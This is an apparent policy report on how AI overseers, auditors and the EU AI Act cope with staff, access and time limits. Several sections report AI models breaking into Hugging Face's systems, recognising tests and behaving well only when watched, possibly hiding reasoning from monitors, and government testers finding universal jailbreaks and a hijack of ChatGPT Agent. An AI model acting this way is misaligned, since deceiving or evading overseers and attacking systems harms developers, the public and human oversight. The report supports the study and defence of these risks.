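The AI Act's strictest rules for AI systems cover "high-risk" uses, such as some biometric systems and AI that controls the safety of a regulated product. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment to delay them, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. According to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*, the rules for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into safety-regulated products on 2 August 2028.

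The Commission's proposal linked the delay to a lack of harmonised standards, the technical documents that turn a law's general duties into requirements a company can check. It also cited the missing system for assessing conformity, which includes the bodies that test and certify products. Some high-risk systems need a certificate from one of these bodies, which a national "notifying authority" must first approve. So a country that hasn't appointed its notifying authority can't approve any certifiers, even if it has plenty of engineers.

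Better access to models would not have fixed this, because a company willing to open all its records would still have had no agreed standard to meet and perhaps nobody to certify its product. This is one of the clearest cases for the capacity view, although the shortage was more of institutions and agreed documents than of evaluators. Politics also contributed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times found fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation.

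The delay is less relevant to frontier developers, because the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2026. It mainly disadvantages people affected by high-risk systems, who must wait at least 16 months longer for the protection of the stand-alone rules.

### How many national authorities are ready?

Each EU country had until 2 August 2025 to appoint a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority, which investigates AI systems and can impose penalties. In March 2026, the European Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Three of the eight were still awaiting a final national decision in a version of the list on the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page.

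That list understates progress because governments can appoint an authority before the Commission records it. In a fuller count dated 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that nine countries had appointed both authorities, twelve had appointed one or had announced or drafted plans, and six had appointed neither. Spain had set up a dedicated AI agency in 2023 but was in the middle group because its notifying authority existed only in a draft law.

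Germany probably became the tenth country in July. Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring* reported that the law putting the country's telecoms and energy regulator in charge took effect on 29 July. The draft law had given that regulator both roles. Austria still had no authority the next day, according to its Green party (Grüne, 2026), which blamed a year of quarrels over who should be responsible. The party is in opposition, but the June count also listed Austria among the six.

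The June count included Denmark among the nine because a 2025 law had named its authorities, but there was still a gap in supervision. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that the government had not decided who would supervise the Act's transparency rules, such as the duty to label deepfakes. A bill to settle this had lapsed when Denmark held an election in March. The chair of the country's Data Ethics Council said that someone who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

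The best-supported figure for late 2026 is therefore about ten countries out of 27. It may be too low, because Poland's lower house had passed its bill in June and other countries may have finished in the autumn. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) mapped 72 bodies in 30 European countries by September, but some countries have several bodies, so the total doesn't show how many countries are ready. The law firm CMS argues in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that governments did comply, because existing product-safety bodies count too. This may be legally correct, but bodies with experience inspecting machinery can't necessarily examine the software inside it.

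Far less is known about how well countries have funded their AI Act authorities than about which bodies they have named. The Act requires countries to give these authorities adequate staff, funds and infrastructure, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) stressed that enforcement would depend on these resources. In Germany, the EU's largest economy, the regulator has taken on the AI Act along with several other digital laws, yet the federal government planned no extra posts in its division for services and platforms. Moraht (2026), in *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher*, called the gap between the regulator's staff and its calculated needs huge. Ireland did more, opening a national AI office in July 2026 with a chief executive and a duty to share technical expertise with other Irish regulators. There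 is no good basis for saying that even most of the ten countries have funded their authorities properly.

The Commission can take a country to court for missing the deadline to name its AI authorities, but its record on the EU's deforestation law suggests that it may wait a long time. Countries had to name authorities under that law by 30 December 2023. EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) reported that the Commission sent its first formal letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland in November 2026 and gave them two months to reply. At the same speed, it would open its first cases over AI authorities in about June 2028.

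These gaps matter a great deal for an employer's hiring software but very little for a test of GPT-6.2 Astra, because the AI Office, not the national authorities, supervises general-purpose models.

### Why audits go out of date

An audit describes a company and its models over a particular period. Afterwards, the developer may retrain the model, change its standing instructions, loosen a filter or connect it to new tools. Any of these changes can make a dangerous ability easier to use. A finding can also become outdated when the developer changes nothing, because users discover a new way around the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

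The AAL-2 audits described earlier take months at least. If a developer replaces its flagship model every two months, auditors who focus on one model may publish their conclusions after most customers have moved to the next. Evidence about the company stays useful longer, because practices such as how managers approve releases may stay the same through several models.

Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when one of them fails. An auditor might conclude that a model can't help a beginner carry out a cyberattack as long as a certain filter is running and the model has no internet access. If the developer then added internet access, the finding would lapse until someone repeated the test. Brundage and colleagues would combine occasional deep reviews of matters that change slowly, such as safety culture, with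 extra reviews after a release or serious incident and constant automated checks of the model's behavior.

Continuous monitoring would require more from both the developer and the overseer. The developer would have to give the overseer permanent access and report changes promptly, including changes to models that only its own staff use. Through an ordinary API connection, an overseer could ask the same questions every day and notice when the answers changed, but it couldn't test those internal models. The overseer would also need automated tests, engineers to maintain them and someone available to judge whether an alarm was real.

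At the costs worked out in the previous section, repeating the 500-question test every week would take about $4,600 a year in model fees. Repeating the main runs of the long agent test would cost $24,400 a week for model fees and virtual computers, or about $1.27 million a year. Doing this for five models would take $6.3 million of CAISSI's $10 million budget before it paid any staff. An overseer could reasonably run cheap tests all the time and keep the expensive ones for major changes to a model, but only if it hears about those changes.

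### CAISSI's independence

Faster and more frequent tests help the public only if the results reach people who can use them. In the United States, that link has weakened since CAISSI stopped publishing its research. In an Associated Press story that ABC News published in November 2026, two anonymous former officials said the centre had been asked to report informally to the White House.

The new reporting line probably didn't cause the halt. Members of Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped releasing its reports on AI systems, well before the former officials described the request as recent. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Departures and the lack of a permanent director may explain part of the halt, since a report takes time to write and someone has to approve it. They explain a complete stop less convincingly,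 because even a small team can post short summaries of finished tests. There are good reasons to keep some results secret, such as the details of a biological-weapons test, but the centre can redact those from its reports.

Whatever caused the halt, the two events expose a weakness in the centre's independence. Its managers apparently can't guarantee that they will publish an unwelcome finding, or that officials with a political interest in it won't see it first and ask for changes. The Associated Press gave no example of the White House altering or muting findings, as critics fear it could. But outsiders can't rule it out when they have no reports to compare with their own tests, and this uncertainty is damaging even if no findings were changed.

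The earlier model, in which the number of tests is min(S, C, A), leaves this problem out. Let p be the share of finished tests whose results reach the public or Congress without political changes. Then

results the public can rely on = p × min(S, C, A).

In the worked example, doubling both staff and compute raised the number of tests from 3 to 6. If p is zero, the public learns nothing in either case. Greater access has the same limitation, because a team with full use of a model's weights would learn more but still not publish it. Extra tests could still do some good, because CAISSI can privately tell a developer about a flaw and the White House can act on what it learns. But Congress, foreign governments and customers would have to trust both without seeing the results.

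Fixing this requires rules about who controls the findings. Congress could require the centre to publish a summary of each test by a fixed date, send the full version to a congressional committee, and give its director a fixed term. These steps would cost far less than hiring a hundred engineers, but they may be harder to enact because an administration would have to accept limits on its own control. If closer ties to the president brought the centre more money, S and C might rise, but p could fall.

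### Knowing about a danger and being able to act

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Once the post was out, however, lack of information was no longer the main obstacle to acting.

The first obstacle was legal. The AI Office's enforcement powers didn't begin until 2 August. Even then, it was unclear whether the Act covered the break-in, because the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release. An inspector with complete logs of the incident might still have struggled to show that OpenAI had broken a rule.

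For conduct the Act does cover, the AI Office can first demand documents. If those are insufficient, or if its scientific panel formally warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself and demand access, including to source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit for refusing information or access is 1% or €7.5 million. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

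By late November the Commission was still on the first step, requesting information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a report that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent incidents, asking how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. An open letter from three civil society groups, supported by members of the European Parliament and researchers, urged the EU to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines.

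It is hard to tell how much of this caution comes from limited capacity. The safety unit is small, and questioning developers takes less work than evaluating their models. The open letter also called for more capacity to check what developers say about their own models, since the Act's most demanding duties depend on those declarations. But political will matters too. The New York Times reported in September that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and her colleagues had not decided whether to step up regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. Another hundred evaluators could tell them more about the danger, but they would still have to decide whether to accept that harm.

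Unlike UK AISI, the AI Office at least has powers it can use. In the United States, President Trump asked the leading companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance.

### What slowness protects

Some of the delay is justified. An order to withdraw a model could interrupt services that millions of people use and cost its developer billions, so the developer should be able to see the evidence and respond to it. The evidence may also need revision. Cheating complicated METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example. A regulator that fined a company based on the first version of such a measurement might well lose in court, and companies would then have less reason to fear its next decision.

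Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in an audit but not influence its conclusions. The AI Act similarly lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before demanding access or ordering changes. If the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This may be quicker than a contested fine, though Christoph warns that accepting vague promises would teach developers that the office wants to avoid confrontation.

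Haste can also make a regulator dependent on the industry. An agency told to write rules in six weeks would probably borrow much of its text from the companies. Vaintrob makes the related argument that governments that put off adopting AI themselves, then rush after a crisis, will have less time for testing and security and less bargaining power with suppliers. But long procedures can favour the industry too, because companies can afford to keep lobbyists in Brussels for years and most citizens' groups can't.

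These arguments justify time for replies, appeals and public consultation, but not Austria's quarrel over which office should be responsible, which didn't give anyone a fairer hearing. The Danish case is easier to defend, because a new parliament is entitled to reconsider an old government's bill. Still, companies had to obey rules that no authority was yet ready to explain, and a Danish business group complained that its members couldn't postpone their own duties until the next parliamentary year.

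The right speed also depends on how easily a step can be reversed. A demand for documents or a repeat test does limited harm if it proves unnecessary, so an overseer can order one within days. A large fine or a permanent ban deserves months of argument. Temporary restrictions on a model that may be dangerous are difficult to time, because waiting for firm evidence could expose the public to the harm the overseer is trying to prevent.

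## How far do limits on access hold evaluators back?

An overseer with plenty of staff, money and time can still examine only what a developer lets it see. The developer usually decides who tests a model, which version they get, how long they have it and what they may publish. The best evidence that limits on access hold evaluators back comes from skilled evaluators who report that developers refused them access they knew how to use.

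### Access at the end of 2025

Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside testing as it stood in December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as any member of the public. A few got a model before its launch, though rarely more than a few weeks before. Evaluators almost never saw training data, a model's internals or even basic documents about its training. In the pilots with the deepest access, evaluators also got some reasoning text, a version of the model with fewer safeguards, a few internal documents, one staff interview and private assurances from the company on specific points.

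Developers took part in outside testing voluntarily and negotiated a separate, confidential contract with each evaluator, so regulators and the public rarely knew what the evaluator had agreed not to test or publish. OpenAI and Anthropic worked regularly with outside testers. Google DeepMind often mentioned outside testing without naming the testers, and Meta, Mistral and xAI took part less consistently.

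Even the access evaluators had was unreliable. Some providers switched to a weaker model when their servers were busy, or updated the model during a test, without telling anyone. Companies also often declined to promise that they wouldn't train on an evaluator's questions, and such training could make those questions useless for testing later models.

Brundage and colleagues add that shortages of time and resources may be the biggest barrier to rigorous assessment. This supports both the view that limited access holds evaluators back and the view that limited capacity does. A lack of time is largely a limit on access, because developers set the testing period, but evaluators also have small budgets and teams.

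### Why black-box access is not enough

Casper and colleagues, a group from MIT, Harvard, Apollo Research and several other institutions, argued in 2024 that outside evaluators need more than a model's outputs. They said that evaluators can seldom work out how a system behaves in general from the inputs they happen to try, and that the results can be unreliable. When a black-box test does find a failure, it gives the developer little help in fixing it. Casper and colleagues therefore wanted auditors to look inside models and read company records, with technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks. Their paper reviewed testing methods and did not measure how many more dangers auditors find with deeper access.

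The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without explaining what that means in practice, so Charnock and colleagues proposed a level of access for each standard in the Code. They expect deeper access to reduce false negatives, where a test misses a danger the model has.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A model that behaves well only during tests would pass a black-box evaluation. Risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. Apollo concludes that evaluators should work inside the company throughout development, with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it would do some of the work itself, but the point about procedures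 is hard to dispute, since no test of a finished model can show how the company monitored it during training.

### What evaluators gained in 2026, and what developers refused

Access improved a good deal in 2026. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists its contributions to developers' system cards, including one for Meta's Muse Spark in May and one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July. For Sol, Apollo also tested checkpoints, saved versions of the model from before its release. When METR examined the most capable internal models at four companies early in the year, the companies redacted almost nothing important to its conclusions, and METR marked the exceptions in its report.

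In September, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "employee-like access" too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive such access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

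METR's staff could see much more than before, but they couldn't publish all of it. Anthropic heavily redacted the October assessment and said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

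OpenAI's programme is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internals of models. The table summarises terms from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes OpenAI and Apollo at length.

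| Assessor | What OpenAI agreed to | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | The first phase covers only that run |
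| Transluce | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning text and some of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI decides on any request for more |
| Goodfire | Analysis of model internals, to monitor and debug training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what evaluators are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships,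 and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Transluce states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo wants to know whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. An attempt in the part Apollo can see would answer that question, but if it finds none, the models may still have tried in a part it couldn't see.

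Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. The pilots support the access view more strongly than the 2025 conditions did. Apollo has six skilled people, working space, and the tools and computing it needs for tests, but what it can learn still depends on how much OpenAI will show it.

### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they now had much less time with a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers also often had to share one connection with other testers, so they quickly reached the developer's cap on how much text could pass through it. Axios didn't count how many evaluators this affected, and the shortest periods aren't universal, since METR had 10 business days with Opus 5.5 in September.

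Caps and short access periods make each other worse. The long agent test priced earlier has 50 tasks, each run ten times at 50 million tokens a run, or 25 billion tokens in all. Suppose a connection can carry 2 million tokens a minute (an invented figure), counting cached text. One tester using it day and night would need almost nine days to finish the test, while four testers sharing it equally would each need about five weeks. The table shows how many of the 500 runs each tester could finish.

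| Testing period | Sole use of the connection | Shared equally by four testers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 172 | 43 |
| 2 weeks | 500 | 201 |
| 5 weeks | 500 | 500 |

With three days on a shared connection, a tester couldn't try every task even once. With two weeks, it could try each task about four times instead of ten. If the true success rate on a task is one half, that would raise the standard error of the estimate from about 16 to 25 percentage points. A larger compute budget wouldn't help, because the tester couldn't use it in time. More staff would help only a little, by choosing the most informative tasks.

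### Does it all come down to goodwill?

Lawrence Chan says evaluators face short testing periods, limited access and expensive tests because companies share their models voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan told Axios. Such an evaluator can't insist on another week or a faster connection, or make the developer pay for an expensive test. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may also soften their conclusions to keep their access.

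METR's experience is evidence against the strongest form of the worry that evaluators who criticise a developer will lose access. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report covering AI research and development, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It criticised a survey of how people used the model for its small sample and its framing, among other problems. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than before. But METR is the best-known evaluator in the field and takes no money from AI companies, so a developer that wants to look open has good reason to keep working with it. A small firm that depends on one developer's fees may be more cautious, and outsiders usually can't tell when an evaluator has left out a criticism.

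Chan's argument implies that a legal right of access would ease all three problems. It would help most with time and connections. A law could set a minimum testing period before release and require the developer to reserve enough computing power for each tester.

Better access would help less with cost. In the worked example, model fees made up $27,000 of the $53,100 bill, so a law that eliminated those fees would cut the test's cost roughly in half. Human comparisons and unpublished software flaws would cost as much as before.

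A right of access would not directly create evaluators either, and Chan did not say it would. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's argument about funded demand suggests that firms would have a reason to hire and train people if the law also required audits. That would take years, and at first more clients would compete for the same few hundred people. Apollo's six-person team at OpenAI is 30 to 40% of the 15 to 20 staff that Brundage and colleagues counted at Apollo in January. Apollo couldn't send teams that size to four developers unless it has grown a great deal since then.

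A shortage of evaluators can weaken a right of access. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company's duty to get an outside evaluation depends on finding qualified assessors, so it may have to accept less scrutiny when they are scarce. A legal right also has little effect until someone uses it. By late November, the AI Office had not gone beyond requests for information, while the UK's AI Security Institute had obtained a lot of access through goodwill alone.

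A law could also take away developers' power to choose who examines them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Evaluators would then have less reason to please a company to win future work. But opt-in fees from companies would fund the system, so the most reluctant developers might stay out.

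### Reasons for restricting access

Some restrictions protect sensitive information, while others mainly protect the company. Evaluators can often overcome the first kind by agreeing to safeguards. The table lists six common reasons for refusing access, although a single refusal may have several.

| Reason | What the developer holds back | Would confidentiality safeguards be enough? |
|---|---|---|
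| Trade secrets | Training methods, use of computing power | Usually enough for evaluators to see the evidence, but not to publish it |
| Security of the weights | Copies of the model | Mostly, if evaluators work on the developer's machines |
| Privacy | Customers' conversations, employees' messages | Partly |
| Legal liability | Records and remarks that could be used in court | Partly, but legal protection would do more |
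| Release schedules | Days of testing before launch | No |
| Fear of bad findings | Anything that might embarrass the company | No |

Companies already show trade secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive documents to only a few members of an audit team, on the company's premises. This informs the evaluator well, as METR's October assessment showed, but the public still can't check the evidence. The same is true of information that could help criminals, such as details of how a model might assist with a biological weapon. A government body with security clearances or a company's board could read the full version.

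Evaluators can study a model's weights without taking them away, by running tests on the developer's own servers, behind its own security. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and point to precautions from other industries that would reduce the risk, such as dividing sensitive duties among several people. Cryptography could eventually reduce the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, lets a company prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

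Evaluators, like developers, have information to keep secret, especially their test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) therefore argues for safeguards that protect both sides, and explores cryptographic and hardware methods of providing them. With such safeguards, a developer that objects to outside testing on confidentiality grounds could accept it without giving up anything it says it needs to protect.

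Personal privacy is harder to protect. Slack messages could reveal how employees really discuss a risk, but they also contain medical news, complaints about managers and gossip. Software could search them for safety topics and remove names, though an evaluator would have to trust the search. Privacy is a reasonable objection to giving outsiders the whole archive, but a weaker one to letting them request messages about a particular safety decision.

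Fear of lawsuits may explain why OpenAI wants to confirm employees' statements before Apollo publishes them, although a company might also want to correct an employee who was wrong. Secrecy protects a company only until a court orders it to hand over its documents. Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbours", which could reduce the penalty for a company that finds a violation through an audit, reports it promptly and fixes it. Evaluators need protection too. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. Some tests require breaking a company's terms of use, for example to see whether it notices an abusive customer. Special permission could spoil such a test, because the company would know whom to expect.

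To give evaluators more time before a launch, the developer has to delay the release or let them start earlier, on checkpoints. A confidentiality agreement can't solve this problem. The developer also has to spare staff to support the evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a liaison. Evaluators who start earlier are testing an unfinished model, so they would still have to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

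Of the reasons a company might refuse access, fear of bad findings is the hardest to detect, because the company can give a more respectable reason instead. A useful sign is whether it keeps refusing after an evaluator offers a safeguard that meets its stated concern. Brundage and colleagues think legitimate reasons for secrecy fall far short of explaining all the current gaps in public reporting, but their evidence doesn't show how much of the rest comes from fear of bad findings.

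The new contracts make it harder to hide this motive. Apollo's terms don't allow OpenAI to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the freedom to explain such limits "meta-transparency". Disclosure makes an unreasonable refusal more embarrassing, but evaluators still lack the evidence that was withheld.

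### Models that never leave the company

Access matters most for models that a developer uses internally and doesn't release. Outsiders can at least buy access to a public model, but they can't query an internal one and may not know it exists.

A model can do serious harm before anyone outside the company has used it. Apollo warns that a misaligned model could start running somewhere in the company without authorisation, or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argued that public release is "just no longer the important barrier for harm". Apollo says tests of the final checkpoint couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened much earlier in development. Brundage and colleagues also expect that developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use or offer them only to selected customers.

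METR has begun to see some of these models, and Transluce will have access to at least one of OpenAI's. But evaluators usually depend on the company to tell them which models it has. To check that the list is complete, they would need records of how the company used its chips, since a large training run missing from the list would show up as unexplained chip use.

Transluce's agreement also prevents it from publishing any results about internal-only models. OpenAI has a plausible commercial reason, because competitors could learn what it is building from even a short summary. Still, the ban is broader than that reason requires, as OpenAI can already request redactions of confidential details. The ban would apply even to a finding, stripped of all technical details, that a model had deceived its developers. The board committee would learn of the finding, but the public might never do so if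 OpenAI didn't release the model.

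## What have evaluators done when they were given access?

If developers' restrictions are the main limit on evaluators, relaxing them should let the same people find more. If staff, money or time is the tighter limit, evaluators should leave much of the new access unused. This is the before-and-after test from growth diagnostics, and several episodes since 2025 allow a rough version of it. None was a controlled experiment on this question. In most of them the developer had agreed to work with that particular evaluator, so the cases over-represent evaluators who could make use of the access.

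### Government attacks on safeguards

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic let the British institute and its American counterpart, then called CAISI, attack the safeguards that stop people from misusing their models. Many of these safeguards are classifiers, programs that watch a conversation for dangerous content. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the safeguards, and especially for universal jailbreaks, which work for many different harmful requests.

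A member of the public who tries this learns little more than whether an attempt worked, and the company may ban their account. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describe government testers who had much more information.

| What testers received | From | How it helped |
|---|---|---|
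| Safeguards still in development | Both | Testers could find faults before launch |
| Versions of the model with some or all safeguards removed | Both | They could beat the model first, then face the defences in stages |
| Internal rules on what to block, and details of the safeguards' design | Both | They could aim at likely weak points |
| Classifier scores | Anthropic | They could see whether a failed attempt had come close |
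| The reasoning text of the monitoring models | OpenAI | They could see why a monitor had missed or caught something |
| Exemption from account bans | OpenAI | They could keep trying |

The British institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some of the weaknesses were in how OpenAI had configured the product, so a test of the model alone would not have covered them. By the end, testers needed sophisticated methods to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off so many alarms while looking for one that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

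At Anthropic, both institutes tested several versions of the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The company restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped only that attack. The testers also built software that automatically strengthened weak attacks. Anthropic concluded that deeper access had led to more sophisticated discoveries, and that a long collaboration finds more complex faults than a single evaluation.

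Black-box testers would probably have missed much of this. OpenAI thinks malicious users without the institute's access and expertise would have had a much harder time finding some of the failures. That also makes those failures less urgent, since few attackers would find them. But attackers can keep trying for years, and one might steal the same internal documents.

The American centre's best-known finding depended less on access. In July 2025 its team attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that lets a model operate a computer for its user. Early access helped the team learn how the system worked, but the attack was on the released product. The team found two flaws that at first looked harmless because other protections blocked them. It then combined them with a way to hijack the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. An intruder could have used it to control the computer session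 and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The scarce resource seems to have been people who understood both conventional hacking and AI agents, as the capacity view would predict.

Both institutes used the access they received, and it helped them find more faults, so a lack of access had been limiting their tests of safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also credits the in-depth access, and NIST confirms that the American centre found security problems at both companies. But nobody ran the same attacks with outputs alone, so we don't know how many more faults the extra access revealed. Both companies were also describing partnerships they wanted to present as successful, and neither mentioned any access that the institutes had been too busy to use.

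Neither company disclosed how many government staff took part. OpenAI's only labour figure is for its other tests of the biological safeguards, which took more than 5,000 hours, or about three person-years. If the British institute spent as much time over its three months, it used roughly an eighth of its 90 or so technical staff. Seven developers offering such access at once would then have occupied nearly all of them. The institute's real effort may have been much smaller or larger, but if every developer granted access, the limit could become staff instead. OpenAI also had to build special versions of its systems for the testers, so each new evaluator takes up time from the developer's engineers.

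### METR's review of a safety argument

Checking a company's argument that its model is safe is harder than attacking a safeguard. Attackers know when they have succeeded, but the evidence that would undermine the company's argument may be in records the reviewer doesn't know about.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. They based their argument on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

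For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received the unredacted report, Anthropic's internal review, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule that Opus 4 fell below one of its danger thresholds. METR ran no new tests of the model for the review. It sent Anthropic a list of assumptions its judgement would depend on, such as that training had not penalised the model for reasoning openly about misbehaviour, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that someone might notice a false one.

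Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning text. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which would weaken the claim that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning. Nobody could easily have discovered this by prompting the model, since the evidence concerned how Anthropic had trained it. METR needed only the right to question Anthropic and enough expertise to recognise which answer needed a follow-up.

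An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Of the 16 claims METR graded, it agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with 2. Its main remaining disagreement was that Opus 4 might pursue harmful goals almost reflexively, without any reasoning that a monitor could read. METR still judged the risk of sabotage to be low. Anthropic had the right to check the review for confidential information before publication, but made no changes.

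A "small team" did the work in about nine and a half weeks, from 20 August to 26 October 2025. Even five people working on it full-time would have spent less than one person-year, compared with at least four for the thorough model tests that experts described to Stein and colleagues. An organisation of METR's size has enough staff to do work on this scale for one company at a time.

METR did run short of people, interviews and test material. Anthropic's confidentiality terms at first kept the material within the small team, so other METR staff couldn't help until the company relaxed them. METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the checklist answers, to look for inconsistencies. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but METR had done only one interview by the time it finished. It gave no reason, though it may have lacked time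 or willing employees. METR also considered testing Anthropic's monitors with its own collection of transcripts of misbehaving models. It dropped the idea because the misbehaviour in them didn't match what the monitors looked for, and more access would not have provided suitable transcripts.

Anthropic estimated how much more computing power it had used to train Opus 4 than it had used for earlier models. It explained its method, but METR couldn't directly verify the numbers. Doing so would have required better access to the underlying records and people able to audit them.

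METR has since repeated the exercise. On 12 March 2026, it published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and the other shared with METR on 3 March (METR, 2026). In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the second version, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. Its critical review of Anthropic's report on AI research and development followed in May. METR did this while also assessing four companies' internal models, and the companies had no right to approve the resulting industry-level report. A lack of staff evidently didn't prevent METR from regularly reviewing one developer in this depth. METR warned, however, that the four-company pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, which would have taken more work.

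### Testing the auditors with a planted aim

The fact that METR agreed with Anthropic doesn't prove that its review would have caught a false conclusion, because a reviewer whom the company had fooled would publish much the same thing as one who had correctly accepted a sound argument. Researchers can test whether auditors catch problems by planting a flaw in a model and checking whether the auditors find it.

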